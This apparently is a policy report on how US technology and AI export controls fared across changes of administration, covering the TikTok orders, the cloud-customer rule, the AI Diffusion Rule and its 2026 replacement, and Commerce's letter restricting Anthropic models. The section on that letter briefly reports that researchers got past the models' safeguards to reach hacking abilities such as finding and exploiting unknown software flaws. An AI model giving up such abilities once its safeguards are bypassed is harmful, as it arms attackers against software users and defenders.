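In February 2021 the government asked the courts to pause the TikTok and WeChat cases, and on June 9 Biden revoked Trump's three orders against TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese apps. Instead, he told Commerce to examine apps with links to foreign adversaries under its supply-chain procedures, and in 2023 the department added criteria for such apps to its supply-chain rule. Biden left in place a separate order from August 2020 that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business.

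The TikTok ban, first issued as an order and then revoked, came back in a stronger legal form as a statute. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump returned to office and told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He renewed the extension several times that year while he pursued a sale. Despite the stronger legal form, Americans lost access to TikTok for less than a day over the whole period.

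### Executive Order 13984 and the cloud-customer rule

On his last full day in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which covers companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that rent out servers over the internet. Hackers abroad were renting American machines, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could get the records. The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring these providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and record each one's name, address, national identification number, means of payment and internet addresses. Commerce would also be able to block accounts for people or countries linked to attacks, but no sooner than 180 days after the final rules.

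Allison and Triolo connect the order to the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers linked to Russia got into American government networks. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), counted the order among a flurry of late national security actions on technology. The Federal Register published the order on January 25, five days after Biden took office. SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* correctly noted that the order would stand unless Biden repealed it. But providers did not have to do anything until Commerce finished a rule.

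Commerce missed the July 18, 2021 deadline for proposing a rule. Two months later it published an advance notice, which asks the public questions before an agency drafts a rule, and received 21 comments. Most of the companies and groups that commented expected substantial costs. Some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others warned that foreign customers would switch to foreign providers. According to Allison and Triolo, the effort stalled amid this resistance. Nobody could sue over the missed deadline, because the order included the usual clause saying it created no rights enforceable against the government.

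The Biden administration revived it because Chinese companies could still rent time on the AI chips that the 2022 and 2023 controls stopped them from buying. Biden's October 2023 order on AI told Commerce to require reports when foreign customers used American cloud services to train large AI models. Nover's *Enter the cloud wars* quotes Raimondo's explanation to Reuters in January 2024 that the chips under export control were in American cloud data centers, so the government also had to think about closing off that route.

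On January 29, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) finally proposed a rule, about two and a half years late. It combined the two presidents' orders:

- Providers would have to run a program for identifying customers, verify those who were foreign, and make their foreign resellers do the same. For a company, they would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it.
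- Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce would set the technical threshold, possibly by the amount of computing power used in training.
- Commerce could restrict accounts for particular countries or people after an investigation.

BIS made some concessions to industry. It dropped the collection of national identification numbers as too burdensome, left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and offered exemptions to companies with good security practices. It expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule.

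The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, complained in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that almost a decade after the government first declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks, it had still published little evidence about the threat or how the rule would reduce it. Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to derail it.

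Biden left office without finishing the rule that would have required cloud providers to verify their customers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a tracker entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported in spring 2026 that providers still had no binding duty to verify customers, although both administrations had proposed one. It also describes how Shenzhen University used Amazon's cloud service to reach Nvidia chips that it could not legally buy. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

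Procedure probably explains some of the delay. Trump had based the order on IEEPA and told Commerce to propose the rules for public comment, so BIS could not simply publish a binding text as it does under ECRA. In the last months of 2024, the agency was also preparing the AI Diffusion Rule and other chip rules. It could not easily have issued the cloud rule under ECRA, because it had said in a 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, it did so by regulating the chips in the data centers.

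The order has stayed in force from Trump's first term through all of Biden's presidency and into Trump's second term. It depends on a national emergency that lapses unless the president renews it every year. A message from Biden to Congress, printed in January 2025 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13*, cited the order as part of that emergency. Trump's renewal notices in the Federal Register, published in 2025 and March 2026, both list it. They also record that he had revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training in the proposed rule, but the proposed identity checks still have a presidential order behind them.

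Renewing the emergency is a deliberate act, but it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to keep this particular order, because the same emergency supports sanctions on foreign hackers that no president would want to drop. A statistical study would count Executive Order 13984 as having survived two changes of party, yet in nearly six years it has not required any company to check its customers. The order is mainly useful to a future administration, which could take up the 2024 proposal without first issuing a new order.

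### Trump's AI orders

Biden also kept both AI executive orders from Trump's first term, neither of which restricted what companies could build or sell. The first, from February 2019, directed agencies to prioritize AI research, open up more government data and plan how they would regulate AI. The second, from December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish lists of how they used it.

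Agencies were slow to carry out the orders. Researchers at Stanford University found in late 2022 that roughly half had not published the required lists. That December, Congress strengthened the second order by writing a similar duty into law, and Biden's 2023 AI order also built on the lists. When Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, his own older and more modest order was still in place. A president has little reason to spend time on a predecessor's order that puts no burden on outsiders, even if agencies ignore much of it.

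### Why some controls lasted

Court defeats are a better guide than issue dates to which of Trump's late technology controls Biden kept. Judges blocked the TikTok and WeChat orders and two company listings on which the investment order depended, and Biden revoked or rewrote all of these. He kept the Huawei rules, the SMIC entry and the supply-chain rule, which no court had ruled against. The legal basis does not fully explain the difference, because the supply-chain rule and the cloud order relied on the same emergency powers as the app bans. The bans were more vulnerable in court because they would have cut millions of Americans off from services they used to talk to one another, and the emergency law specifically protects such communication.

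It is unclear how much the court defeats mattered. The investment order is the best evidence that they did, since Biden kept the policy and removed the part that had failed in court. The app cases are less clear. The government asked for a pause before the appeals courts had ruled, which suggests that Biden's officials did not much want to win. They also never tried to defend the January 2021 order on eight apps, which no court had blocked.

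The controls that lasted were also easy to adjust. BIS could grant more or fewer licenses for Huawei from year to year without changing the rule, and Commerce could choose its own targets under the supply-chain rule. The app orders were much less flexible. A president who wanted a milder policy on TikTok had to change the order or leave it unenforced.

The main rival explanation is that the two parties agreed on China. By 2021 both regarded Huawei as a security threat, and Raimondo's confirmation showed that even hesitating over it was politically risky. Biden also kept most of Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, which he had criticized as a candidate and which had little in common legally with a chip rule. But agreement on China can't explain why he treated these technology controls differently from one another, since those he revoked also targeted Chinese companies. It better explains why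 he abandoned so little outright, replacing even the app bans with a review.

Inertia explains some of the rest. The cloud order suggests that a control can last because nobody bothers to remove it. A small export control on AI software is harder to explain that way. In January 2020 BIS began to require a license to export certain programs that train neural networks to analyze satellite images, except to Canada. The control would have expired after a year, but Trump's officials renewed it in January 2021, two weeks before they left office. Biden's officials renewed it a year later, when it would otherwise have expired.

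## The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 to November 2026

On January 15, 2025, five days before the handover to Trump, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send the most advanced AI chips to any country in the world. The rule was more ambitious than anything in the mixed collection of late technology controls that Trump's officials had left Biden in 2021. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations until November 2026. It then removed most of the rule and, in the same document, imposed new license requirements on five countries that the old rule had also covered.

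### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and a few dozen more, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement worldwide, with exceptions for buyers that officials considered safe. The rule covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and some less powerful chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

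The rule divided countries into three groups:

- The first was 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could receive chips in those countries without a license. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or let outsiders use them to train the most advanced models.
- The second was China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, for which BIS kept its existing strict controls.
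- The third was everyone else, well over 100 countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Brazil.

For the third group, BIS rationed computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The rule allowed each country in the third group 790 million TPP in licensed chips from 2025 to 2027. Dividing 790 million by 15,800 gives 50,000 H100s. The same division converts the rule's other main limits:

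| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One approved data-center company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The rule set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so a country that bought newer chips with twice the TPP of an H100 would have reached its limit with half as many chips.

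Suppose an imaginary country, Norland, belonged to the third group. A university there could have bought 1,500 H100s in a year without a license if it bought them directly rather than through a distributor. A company that wanted 30,000 would have needed a license and would probably have received one, because BIS presumed approval until a country reached its limit. If a second company had then asked for another 30,000, only 20,000 would have fitted within the limit. Norland's government could have raised the limit, up to double, by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips.

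Companies that wanted more could apply for one of two authorizations for data centers. The national version let a company that took strict security measures build up to the higher limits in the table without using up the country's allowance. The universal version let companies from the United States and the 18 partners build data centers in most of the world without separate licenses, but limited where they could put their computing power. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put no more than 250,000 outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 70,000 of those in any one country.

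Another exception allowed private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries to receive chips in order to develop, produce or store them. BIS included it to avoid disrupting supply chains.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first export control on the weights of AI models, under a new classification number, 4E091. BIS reasoned that a thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards and send copies anywhere in the world. The control applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS chose that threshold because smaller models were already in use around the world, and its experts expected the next generation to be much more dangerous.

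A company based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could still store such weights in most countries if it met security standards. BIS would deny licenses to other companies by default. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology.

BIS kept the control narrow. It exempted published weights and any unpublished model no more capable than the best published one. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from the control. The rule placed no new limits on using a model through an app or API, and it did not require licenses for the foreign staff of American developers.

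### In force before the handover, binding after it

BIS put the interim final rule into effect a week before the handover but did not require compliance with most of it until May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for comments. The main security measures for model weights were not due until January 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the delay would give companies time to study and comment on the worldwide requirements before they had to follow them. But it began counting exports toward the quantity limits in January, so that a country could not escape its limit by stockpiling chips before May.

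The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule as binding law, so the next administration had to do something about it. The cloud-customer rule was still only a proposal when Biden left office, and a new administration can ignore a proposal indefinitely.

Data-center companies did not have to obtain an authorization or organize their purchases around a country limit until the compliance date. As a result, few stood to lose an advantage they had already paid for when the administration dropped the rule. An earlier date might have given the rule some corporate defenders, but it would also have provoked more anger from companies that disliked it.

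### The argument over the rule

The officials who wrote the rule argued that Chinese companies would get around controls aimed only at China. They cited reports that such companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see where the largest shipments were going and attach conditions to them. The officials accepted that foreign companies needed many chips to develop useful applications, and that American developers might need data centers abroad to stay ahead.

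The rule also aimed to influence where companies trained the most advanced models. BIS set limits for approved national companies so that their chip clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected frontier developers to need. It argued that spreading models more gradually would give governments time to understand each generation's dangers and develop safeguards. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

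As soon as BIS released the rule, Nvidia complained that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and would weaken America's lead by driving customers to other suppliers. The complaint about gaming computers was overstated, because the rule widened an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. That exception covered exports to every country except those under arms embargoes.

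The argument about rival suppliers was more serious, though it depended on whether anyone else could fill the orders. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. That was too few to replace Nvidia in the short term. Over several years, though, foreign buyers facing American limits would have had more reason to invest in alternatives, and the rule set limits only through 2027.

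Allied governments objected to the ranking itself. The 18 close partners included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out countries such as Poland, Portugal, Greece and Austria. The European Commission said all EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Companies in the excluded countries could still use the small-order exception or apply for an authorization, and their governments could negotiate higher limits.

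That answered the complaint about supply better than the complaint about fairness. BIS said it had chosen the 18 partners because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not explain why Spain qualified and Portugal did not. The division also suited the EU's single market poorly, since companies there routinely operate data centers in several member states.

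The new administration mostly objected to the rule's complexity. BIS now called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised something much simpler, according to Jenner & Block. The text filled 41 pages of the Federal Register and changed ten parts of the EAR. BIS had estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions to the government's workload, but that figure left out most of what companies would spend to secure data centers and track who used them. The objection was fair, but a simpler rule could have kept the worldwide requirement or the limits for particular countries, so complexity alone does not explain why the administration rejected the whole approach.

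### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would stop enforcing the rule and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The comment period had two days left. The public docket has 67 comments, according to the rule's Federal Register record (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

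Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day, on a trip that produced agreements for very large data centers there and in the United Arab Emirates. A limit of 50,000 H100s per country would have obstructed projects of that size, although the data-center authorizations might have allowed some of them. Both countries already needed licenses for advanced chips under the older controls, so the government could still approve or deny sales after it dropped the rule and its limits.

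BIS also warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips anywhere, including Huawei's Ascend models, could violate American export rules and lead to fines or imprisonment. The announcement was therefore not a general retreat from controls on China.

The unenforced text caused particular confusion where the rule had revised an older paragraph on license requirements for advanced chips. A company that thought the announcement suspended the whole paragraph might have concluded that it could sell to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies without a license. BIS corrected that reading in guidance on May 31, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement for those subsidiaries dated from November 2023 and had remained in force. Earlier that month, GAO had found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, which left companies to make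 what Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

The official plan also differed from the announcement. In its published agenda, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework for exporting American AI technology. On February 26, 2026, OIRA received a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported on March 14.

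BIS gave no public reason for the withdrawal. Agencies withdraw rules from review when other departments object, when their own leaders change their minds, or when they want to rewrite the text. Whatever the reason, the administration had apparently been unable to settle on a replacement ten months after promising one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes "mixed signals" in US policy in January 2026, when BIS reopened a route for H200 sales to China while members of Congress were becoming more interested in restricting remote access to chips.

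### The rule of November 19, 2026

The rule that finally replaced Biden's covered remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen a BIS rule written that way. It was probably more than a revised version of the framework BIS had withdrawn in March.

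The new rule removed the control on model weights, several license exceptions and most of the worldwide licensing system. It restored the older license requirements for China and the other countries that BIS had covered before 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new rule kept two important provisions.

One was the exception for chip manufacturing. Many factories in Southeast Asia package chips and assemble servers, so without the exception, a license requirement for countries such as Malaysia would have disrupted the production of American companies' own chips.

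The other was the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before 2025, that rule covered foreign-made chips only when they were going to certain countries or companies. Biden's rule extended it to every destination, so a chip made in Taiwan with American technology always came under the EAR. The new administration had a practical reason to keep this provision, because without it BIS would have had trouble requiring a license for Taiwanese-made chips going to a country such as Brazil, which the older rule did not cover.

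Under one of the two main restrictions the rule then added, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files regular reports.

The other restriction applies to data centers anywhere in the world. Suppliers need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Using the same conversion as before, that is about 760 H100s, which is enough for serious work but far fewer than a frontier training cluster has.

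BIS wrote the data-center requirement to be hard to avoid:

- A company can't split the computing power among several sites if it links them so that they work as one.
- The requirement applies if a data center starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after it has received the chips, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale.
- American chips remain subject to the requirement after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, however small a share of its value they represent.

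Data centers that were already providing that much power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that don't may "face future export restrictions". The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which should help Chinese companies with large consumer businesses abroad. Stan says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

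Companies that relied on BIS's old position that renting out computing power was not an export now also have reason to worry about their past deals. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule contains "contestable" statements about the legality of some earlier arrangements.

### How much of the old rule came back

The Trump administration restored part of Biden's policy toward countries between America's close partners and its adversaries. All five newly covered countries had been in Biden's third group, and they had faced no general license requirement for AI chips before his rule. The main reason for the two rules was also similar, since both administrations worried about chips reaching Chinese companies through third countries.

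But the two rules differ in what they try to control:

| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for advanced chips | Worldwide, with exceptions | The countries covered before 2025, plus five more |
| Fixed allowance for most countries | 790 million TPP through 2027 | No comparable worldwide system |
| American companies abroad | Limits on the share of computing power under the universal authorization | Exempt from the five-country requirement, with reporting |
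| Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers | Indirect limits, mostly on training advanced models | License above 12 million TPP |
| Weights of unpublished models | License above 10²⁶ training operations | Control removed |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Created | Kept |
| Reach over foreign-made advanced chips | Extended worldwide | Kept |

Biden's rule limited how much computing power could be in most countries, even when an American company owned it. The new rule's restrictions depend mainly on who owns the chips and who uses them. An American cloud company can put unlimited computing power in Malaysia without the new country license, provided it doesn't give Chinese customers too much of it. The administration therefore still aims to prevent diversion to China, but no longer aims to keep frontier computing in the United States and a small group of allies.

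The data-center requirement is mostly new. Biden's rule already required companies using the exception for close partners to promise not to let outsiders train the most advanced models on their chips. It also warned American cloud providers about foreign customers who might take controlled weights abroad. But it did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting many chips in Malaysia to serve an existing model. The 2026 rule can require a license for that arrangement, for any use of the chips except the exempt recommendation systems.

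Recent diversion cases seem to explain the timing better than a wish to revive Biden's policy. According to Stan, the rule came out while American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of close scrutiny from Congress, which Democrats had just won. A government facing these cases would probably have imposed some restriction on Southeast Asia even without the AI Diffusion Rule.

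The AI Diffusion Rule still made the new administration's work easier, because it already included the manufacturing exception and extended American authority over foreign-made chips to the whole world. The new administration could use both provisions in its own policy. By the end of 2026, these two technical provisions, which few people had argued about in January 2025, were the most durable parts of the rule.

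For 18 months after the May 2025 announcement, companies could send advanced chips to these five countries without the license that Biden's rule would have required for larger orders. BIS can't recall those chips. It is trying to control how data centers use them by applying the new rule to later changes in use, but enforcing that abroad will be much harder than stopping a shipment before it leaves.

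### Restricting Anthropic's models by letter

The November rule removed the control on model weights five months after a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, dated June 12, 2026, restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and gained access to powerful hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

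Two weeks later, Commerce eased the restriction with a second letter, which allowed approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Commerce then withdrew the original controls on both models, and access returned on July 1. Lutnick said BIS had reconsidered the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

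The first letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, the part of ECRA that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because an export carries an unacceptable risk of helping foreign military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

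The second authority, Section 744.22, was a poor fit for such a broad order. It concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Canadians and Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

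An even more basic problem was that the EAR's restrictions on foreign people inside the United States apply only to the release of controlled technology, and someone who uses a chatbot receives only its answers, not the model's weights or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it had long held that using software remotely was not an export. The case for control was stronger for the few foreign employees who worked directly with the weights.

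Users can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of doing this. Commerce could argue that the possibility of distillation makes every conversation with a model a controlled release, but that seems inconsistent with how the EAR treats software. Harvard Law Review points out that the EAR does not treat giving a foreign person in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

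Two Democratic and two Republican House members also questioned the process in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps that ECRA requires for identifying emerging technologies, and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler later told Congress that Commerce's AI testing center assesses the risks of models.

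An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded what Congress had authorized. This is one of the few kinds of claim that ECRA does not bar. But Commerce withdrew the controls about a week later, which gave the courts less reason to decide whether access to a model counts as an export.

Commerce used this doubtful legal argument even though the regulations already contained a control on advanced AI models, classification number 4E091. Harvard Law Review treats that control as unavailable because BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The number was formally still in the regulations in June 2026, although BIS was not enforcing it.

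Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, it would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted. It covered the export of weights but not ordinary access through apps and programming interfaces, and it exempted the foreign employees of American companies. Commerce might have used it to stop Anthropic from storing the models' weights in certain countries, but not to stop a customer in Toronto from using the models. The letter applied to only one developer, but it was far stricter for that developer than Biden's rule.

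With the letter, the administration also avoided the political damage of enforcing part of a rule it had spent a year condemning. Just Security called the letter a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's hands-off approach to exports of AI models. In July Kessler pointed to Trump's June executive order on AI as the current framework, under which companies can voluntarily show new models to the government before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate, according to S&P Global.

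When the administration removed 4E091 in November, it gave up a published control with a known threshold but kept its claim to a broader power that it could use case by case. The next president will inherit the June letter as a precedent, though no court has approved it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could create a more regular system by putting models with particular technical features into its temporary classification for newly controlled items. A future administration could also reuse much of the old definition in the AI Diffusion Rule, since a BIS repeal, unlike a resolution under the Congressional Review Act, does not prevent the agency from issuing the same rule again.

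## The other controls inherited in 2025, and changes made without a handover

The Trump administration did not keep the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious AI measure it inherited from Biden in January 2025, but it kept most of the others, including every rule aimed mainly at China. The changes that mattered most to Chinese chip buyers came later in Trump's term, and some reversed decisions his own officials had made only weeks or months earlier.

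### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS wrote the October 2022 rule to keep China from getting the computing power to train advanced AI models, which it feared would help the Chinese military. The rule required a license for chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS would deny applications by default. The rule also restricted chipmaking tools and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

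Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and H100, exceeded both limits. The company soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same processing power, and sold them legally for about a year. The October 2023 rule ended those sales by dropping the connection test and requiring a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

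Trump's officials left both rules in place at the handover. BIS still enforces them, and in November 2026 it added five countries to the license requirement. One important part of the rules, the review of applications for chips like the H200, became less strict on January 15, 2026. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

### Executive Order 14110

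Biden's main AI order, signed on October 30, 2023, gave dozens of tasks to agencies but put few direct duties on companies. The most important of those duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defense. Developers had to tell Commerce about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

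Commerce began collecting reports in early 2024. That September, BIS proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly, and estimated that no more than 15 companies were large enough to be affected. The Defense Production Act requires at least 30 days of public comment, so BIS could not issue a binding rule immediately, the way it does with chip rules. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

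Trump revoked the order on his first day, as the Republican platform had promised, and three days later told agencies to find and undo what they had done under it. The reporting duty ended, and BIS never completed its proposal. Trump's June 2026 order revived part of the aim in a much weaker form, through a voluntary arrangement.

A finished rule would have formally outlasted the order, but BIS might soon have stopped enforcing it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

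### The December 2024 rule

The December 2024 rule dealt with China's ability to make its own AI chips. It restricted more chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies had trouble making enough of this memory. BIS released the rule on December 2, together with a second rule that added 140 organizations to the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

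As Faegre Drinker (2024) explains, the rule also added two foreign direct product rules. One covered certain chipmaking tools made abroad with American technology and bound for China. The other covered a wider range of goods for particular companies on the Entity List. BIS exempted equipment from several allied countries with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS also allowed limited exports to less advanced factories and gave exporters eight new warning signs of a suspicious deal.

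Companies had to comply with the last of the controls by December 31, 2024, so the whole rule was binding before the handover. Trump's officials kept it and have announced no general pause in enforcement. China asked for the memory controls to be eased during trade talks in 2025, but the separate classification for this memory was still in the regulations in November 2026.

The rule has a gap that did not come from any change to its text. It controls high-bandwidth memory sold in separate stacks, but memory already built into a processor falls under the rules for that processor. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. So when BIS made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, it also made it possible for China to get the memory inside the chips, though buyers can't easily reuse it in their own processors.

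### The foundry rule

The foundry rule followed a failure at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei used a company called Sophgo to obtain from TSMC millions of processor dies, the unpackaged pieces of silicon inside chips. That figure comes from *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China document that quotes a letter by the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar.

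BIS published its response on January 16, 2025, and required compliance from January 31, eleven days after the handover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025). A foundry exporting a logic chip made at roughly 16 nanometers or below now had to presume that it was an AI chip for data centers. It could overcome that presumption in several ways:

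- BIS had put the chip's designer on a list of approved companies.
- The designer was based in a friendly country and had a temporary "authorized" status. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that after April 13, 2026, designers lose this status 180 days after applying for approval.
- The foundry, or an approved packaging company, confirmed that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The basic limit was 30 billion.

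The presumption had an effect only where AI chips needed a license. Suppose a front company in the imaginary country of Norland orders advanced chips from TSMC. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an AI chip needed a license to go almost anywhere, so TSMC had to check the design or apply for a license. After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement in May 2025, TSMC could argue that even an AI chip could go to Norland without a license, so the presumption no longer mattered. Shipments to China still needed a license under the older rules.

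In June 2026 the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Andy Kim warned that the gap "would substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to computing power, the Miami Herald reported. BIS published guidance on June 17 that did not mention the gap. In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren pointed out that the bureau had first uploaded that guidance under a file name containing "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, and had later renamed the file. The original name suggests that officials at least considered addressing the gap, but it doesn't show why they didn't.

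Warren argued that non-enforcement had removed the license requirement that made the foundry rule work. Moolenaar considered the law unclear and wrote that many chip companies still seemed to assume the rule fully applied. He wanted BIS to confirm that it did or write a replacement. The rule's text did not change for almost two years, but for most of that time it was uncertain how far the rule was enforced outside China.

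On November 19, 2026, in the same document that removed the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave foundries and packagers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where a designer or its parent company is based. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

According to AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC responded immediately by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer obtained an American license. It would generally offer those customers only 28- and 40-nanometer production, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Before that week, TSMC could clear some Chinese designs by checking their technical characteristics, and some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to its 7-nanometer process. At the end of 2026, the foundry rule was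 stricter than the version Biden's officials had written.

### The order on AI data centers

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order to speed up construction of AI data centers on federal land. It required the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each and lease them to private developers. Developers had to pay all construction costs, supply enough clean power to match their demand, and meet security standards.

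Trump did not revoke this order when he revoked other Biden orders on his first day. In April 2025 his Energy Department listed 16 possible sites. On July 23 he replaced Biden's order with his own, which dropped the clean-energy conditions but kept the plan to offer federal land. The text and conditions of Biden's order lasted six months, but much of its substance continued. Biden's order imposed few restrictions on anyone who didn't want a federal site, so it is weak evidence about whether controls survive a change of president.

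### Cars and personal data

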